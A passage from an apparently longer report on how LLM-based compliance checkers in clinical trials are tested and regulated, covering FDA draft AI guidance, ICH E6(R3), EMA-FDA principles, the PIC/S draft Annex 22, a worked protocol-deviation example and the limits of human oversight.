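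An agreement rate pooled across criteria can also hide a serious disagreement. Gumus's first and second judges agreed on 90% of 1,772 decisions about 169 answers, but the second judge penalised 43% of the answers for citing an irrelevant source and the first penalised 1%. That criterion accounted for about 70 of their 180 disagreements. It also affected the results of the main test, where, by Gumus's standard, the second judge's scores separated three pairs of the four models and the first judge's separated none. Without the criterion, neither judge's scores separated any pair.

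The main finding about certainty did hold under both judges. Models often named the right level of certainty and then stated the effect too strongly, for example by leaving out the "may" that weak evidence requires. The first judge found wording that didn't match the certainty in 26.3% of answers, and the second in 27.7%. The judges' disagreement over irrelevant sources is partly about what the rule means, since the first judge often noted that the model had labelled the source as indirect in its answer. Gumus leaves that question to physicians, who will grade 52 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges decided. Gumus fixed the sample and the analysis in advance, but the grading had not begun as of late November 2026.

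## What drug regulators ask of AI beyond accuracy

A drug company that uses an AI compliance checker in a trial may have to justify to a regulator how it tested the checker. As of December 2026, no binding rule in the main American and European texts requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy, or requires a model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The binding rules cover the trial and its records, whatever software the company uses. The texts written specifically for AI are advice or unfinished drafts, although parts of them cover much more than accuracy.

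### The FDA's seven steps

The most detailed text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which came out as a draft in January 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reports that in June 2026 the agency was still working through more than 1,400 comments on it. No final version seems to have appeared since. (Anyone searching for one should know that the agency now writes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", under an executive order that FDA (2026) cites.)

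Even a final version of the guidance would be advice. The word "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. That law includes the federal regulations on informed consent, ethics committees and trials of new drugs, which apply whether or not the company uses AI.

The draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It leaves out drug discovery, and also internal workflows and the writing of submissions, provided these don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A journal's CONSORT checker is therefore outside its scope, while a model that looks for breaches of the protocol in a running trial is probably inside. For such a model, the FDA recommends that the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) should:

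1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will have.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

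Model risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the decision relies less on the model, so the risk is medium. If a model falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model or give up that use.

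The FDA's suggested performance measures include sensitivity, specificity, precision, F1, AUROC and the counts of each kind of error, all with confidence intervals. Plain accuracy is not on the list. The FDA also recommends reporting how well the method used to produce the reference labels performs. RCTBench would not meet that recommendation because it has no published figure for agreement between its annotators.

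The draft recommends that sponsors explain how they estimated the "uncertainty and confidence level of model predictions", and suggests repeatability studies as one way to quantify uncertainty. It doesn't recommend checking whether confidence matches accuracy. It uses the word "calibration", but to mean fine adjustment of a model's output. The closest recommendation is that sponsors describe the agreement between predictions and observed data. A statistician would probably take that to include such a check if the model gives probabilities, but a sponsor whose model gives only verdicts could report an ordinary agreement rate.

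The AUROC on the list doesn't fill this gap either. It measures how well a model's scores separate two kinds of case, such as visits with and without a protocol deviation, not whether the model's confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones.

The FDA sets no numerical pass mark and says only that criteria should be stricter for riskier models. Companies and academics see a similar gap in the agency's proposed pilot programme and want specific metrics and goals for it, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

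### Good Clinical Practice and the European texts

ICH E6(R3), the current version of Good Clinical Practice, applies more directly to the conduct of trials. The International Council for Harmonisation adopted it in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July, and the FDA published it as guidance in September. EU law requires sponsors and investigators to follow its principles. In the United States the guideline is advisory, but federal regulations make the sponsor responsible for monitoring the trial.

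E6(R3) has no separate requirements for AI, so a language model falls under its rules for computerised systems. The sponsor must validate such a system according to its intended use, the importance of its data and its potential to affect participants or the trial's results. The sponsor can hire a contractor to run the system but remains ultimately responsible. Records must be traceable to their origin, and changes must leave an audit trail. These rules make it possible to find out later what a model did and who accepted its output, but they don't require the output to indicate how likely it is to be correct.

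For consent systems, Knott and colleagues add that sponsors should keep model output attributable, original and complete, as data integrity rules require of other trial records. A sponsor could meet these requirements even if the model's answer were wrong, because an audit trail would preserve wrong answers as well as correct ones.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published ten joint principles in January 2026. The principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) include a clear context of use, documented data and regular re-evaluation. The eighth principle recommends assessing "the complete system including human-AI interactions", which is more demanding than testing a model alone. The tenth calls for plain information about performance and limitations. Calibration, confidence and abstention don't appear in any of the ten. These principles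 too are advice, since the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* says developers "can consider" them.

An earlier EMA text, the 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle, is more specific about language models. It warns that they can produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text, and calls for close human supervision when companies use them to draft product information, though reflection papers aren't binding.

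The EU's AI Act is binding, but it probably adds little here. Its demanding rules, including those on human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons judges that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine fall outside that class, and Knott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about quality management software.

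Regulators are preparing more specific rules for trials. According to minutes from EMA (2026), European regulators expected a mature draft of an annex on computerised systems in trials by late 2026 and planned a workshop on AI in clinical development for early 2027. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre plans guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

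### An "undecided" outcome, but not for language models

The clearest request for abstention is in *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft from PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates. The draft covers AI in the manufacture of medicines and their active substances, and doesn't govern trials. It is also meant for the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. EU manufacturers have to follow good manufacturing practice, and inspectors use the guide to judge whether they do, so a final annex would carry more weight than ordinary advice.

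Under the PIC/S draft, a system that classifies products should log a confidence score for each result during testing, where applicable. The model should have a threshold so that it classifies only when suitable. If its confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided" instead of making an unreliable classification. This resembles the threshold rule Kalai and colleagues propose, but the draft doesn't set the threshold, penalize errors or require evidence that the confidence scores are accurate.

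Several other provisions would also improve tests of compliance checkers. Manufacturers should:

- set the pass marks before testing, with separate ones for subgroups where needed, such as defects of different severity;
- require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which means measuring that process first;
- verify the labels, for example through several independent experts, and justify any use of generative AI to produce them;
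- record which features of the data led to each decision in critical uses, and review whether those features were relevant.

CliniCARE-Bench would need a special justification under the third of these because its labels came mostly from a vote of three language models. The last is meant to catch right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

However, the draft covers only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and language models by name, and states that manufacturers should not use them in critical applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, a qualified person must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

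A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, as GPT-4o-mini did for Srinivasan and colleagues. But a manufacturer can validate a fixed classifier once and know that it will treat the same image the same way next month. This is harder with a language model that a supplier updates.

The final annex may not keep the exclusion. Many respondents to the 2025 consultation opposed a categorical ban and preferred risk-based rules, according to GMP Publishing. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a notice of an EMA workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, describes the agency as reassessing its position and seeking evidence on safeguards. The EMA minutes give early 2027 as the planned publication date, so the annex is still a draft.

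The table compares the texts on the six kinds of reliability. "Implied" means a sponsor could reasonably read the text as covering that kind of reliability.

| | FDA draft guidance | ICH E6(R3) | EMA–FDA principles | PIC/S draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice, still a draft | Guideline backed by EU law; advice in the US | Advice | Draft, for manufacturing only |
| Calibration | Implied | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
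| Discrimination | Implied | Omitted | Omitted | Implied |
| Abstention | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Named |
| Grounding | Omitted | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Soundness of process | Implied | Omitted | Implied | Named |
| Consistency | Named | Implied | Implied | Named |

### A model that flags protocol deviations

Suppose a sponsor wants a language model to read a trial's records and flag important protocol deviations. Under E6(R3), these are deviations that could significantly affect the trial's data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being, and the sponsor should define criteria for them. An example would be giving the drug to a patient whose kidney test should have excluded them.

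The question in step 1 is which visits contain an important deviation, but the context of use matters more. If monitors still review every visit and use the flags as a second check, the model has little influence on the outcome. If they review only the flagged visits, they may never find a deviation the model missed. A wrong decision could harm a participant either way, so by analogy with the FDA's two examples, the first use is medium risk and the second is high risk.

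For step 4, the sponsor would test the model on records it hasn't seen, preferably from another trial. Take invented results for 10,000 visits:

| | Important deviation | No important deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 95% and precision is 27%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 85% to 93%, and would be wider if deviations cluster in a few hospitals. A test on 1,000 visits with 20 deviations, of which the model caught 18, would give the same sensitivity but an interval from about 70% to 97%. Meeting the FDA's request for confidence intervals therefore takes real work, because someone has to find and label a few hundred deviations.

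The sponsor would also have to explain who decided what counted as a deviation, how reliable those decisions were and how it estimated the model's uncertainty. Since people act on the flags, the sponsor should test the monitors and the model together. If the model correctly flags 180 of the 200 deviations and monitors wrongly dismiss 18 of those flags, the team catches 162 deviations, or 81%.

Sponsors may be unable to supply some of the recommended evidence. The FDA wants those who use a pre-trained model to specify the data used to train it, but developers of commercial language models seldom disclose that in full. Updates are also a difficulty. The draft recommends continued monitoring and, after a significant change, renewed testing. Makers of medical devices can agree planned updates with the FDA in advance, but Henderson points out in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that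 no equivalent scheme exists for drugs.

A sponsor could follow every recommendation and still not know three things a monitor would want to know. The recommendations don't require the test to show whether the passage cited for each flag supports it, to include visits whose records are too incomplete to label either "deviation" or "no deviation", or to show whether the model was confident about the 20 deviations it missed.

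### What studies should report

Researchers who publish such a test have their own reporting guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It extends the TRIPOD+AI checklist to studies of language models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the sub-items apply to every kind of study. Authors should report the model's version, the settings they used to generate text and how they developed the prompts. If people labelled the data, authors should also report the number of annotators, their background and how well they agreed.

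That would have settled several of the doubts about the studies of trial reports. With the exact prompts, for example, readers could have checked whether Jeon and Lee gave their models the wording of each CONSORT item. But TRIPOD-LLM, like CONSORT, covers only reporting, so a study could satisfy it by fully describing a narrow test.

### The FDA's own assistant

In July 2025, a month after the FDA launched Elsa, its internal language model, CNN reported that Elsa had cited studies that do not exist and misrepresented real research. CNN relied on current and former FDA officials, most of them unnamed. One employee said that anything nobody had time to double-check was unreliable.

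Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, replied that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff didn't have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate. The health department, which oversees the FDA, said CNN had taken the agency's information out of context. It dismissed CNN's sources as disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa.

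Nobody has published a count of the false citations, but Walsh's answer makes it hard to dispute that they could occur. Bilodeau reports that both Makary and Walsh have since left, and quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact for questions on the 2025 draft guidance, as saying that the leadership of the agency's AI efforts is now unclear. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority.

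The draft guidance addresses sponsors and other outside parties, so it doesn't cover Elsa, but its idea of a context of use would still help. An invented reference matters far more in a search for evidence about a drug's safety than in a rough summary that the reader will check against the original. A program could catch references that don't exist. FDA staff have since helped build the drug-label benchmark, which scores a model's citations.

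### Is human oversight enough?

A sponsor could argue that calibration and abstention need no rules of their own, because regulators care about decisions and a person makes them. If the sponsor defines the use, tests the person and the model together and shows that few errors get through, it doesn't matter whether the model's confidence was well founded. People also make errors. Knott and colleagues describe a study at an American hospital in which a model extracted data for quality measures and agreed with human abstractors 90% of the time. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that the human was wrong in 40% of them. A rule that held models to a higher standard than the people they replace could keep a useful tool out of trials.

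Much of this argument is right. Testing the human and AI together gives better evidence than an expected calibration error, and both the FDA's draft and the joint principles call for it. It is also the proper response to the finding that clinicians often accept wrong advice when it looks well supported. But the argument fails if "human oversight" means only that a person signs off the output, because a signature doesn't show how many errors the person catches. Under Annex 22, if a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, the operator's performance needs monitoring, and the operator may have to review every output.

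The argument is weakest where the model's output determines what the person sees. In the example of protocol deviations, monitors who check only the 670 flagged visits can correct all 490 false alarms but won't find the 20 missed deviations. A team test would measure that loss beforehand, but it wouldn't help anyone find the missed cases in the next trial. Reviewing all 9,330 unflagged visits would find them but would remove most of the saving in work. A random check of 500 of those visits would find about one. If the model's confidence were informative enough to put half of the missed deviations among its 500 least confident "no deviation" verdicts, checking those 500 visits instead would find ten.

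Oversight is therefore sufficient when a competent person reviews every case from the original records and someone has measured how well that review works. When people review only some cases, the value of oversight depends on how the model's output guides the selection, and so on the model's discrimination and abstention. The FDA could ask for this evidence without a new kind of rule. Its draft already recommends that sponsors explain how they estimated uncertainty, and the final version could also recommend that they recheck a sample of unflagged cases at each level of confidence and report how many errors they find.
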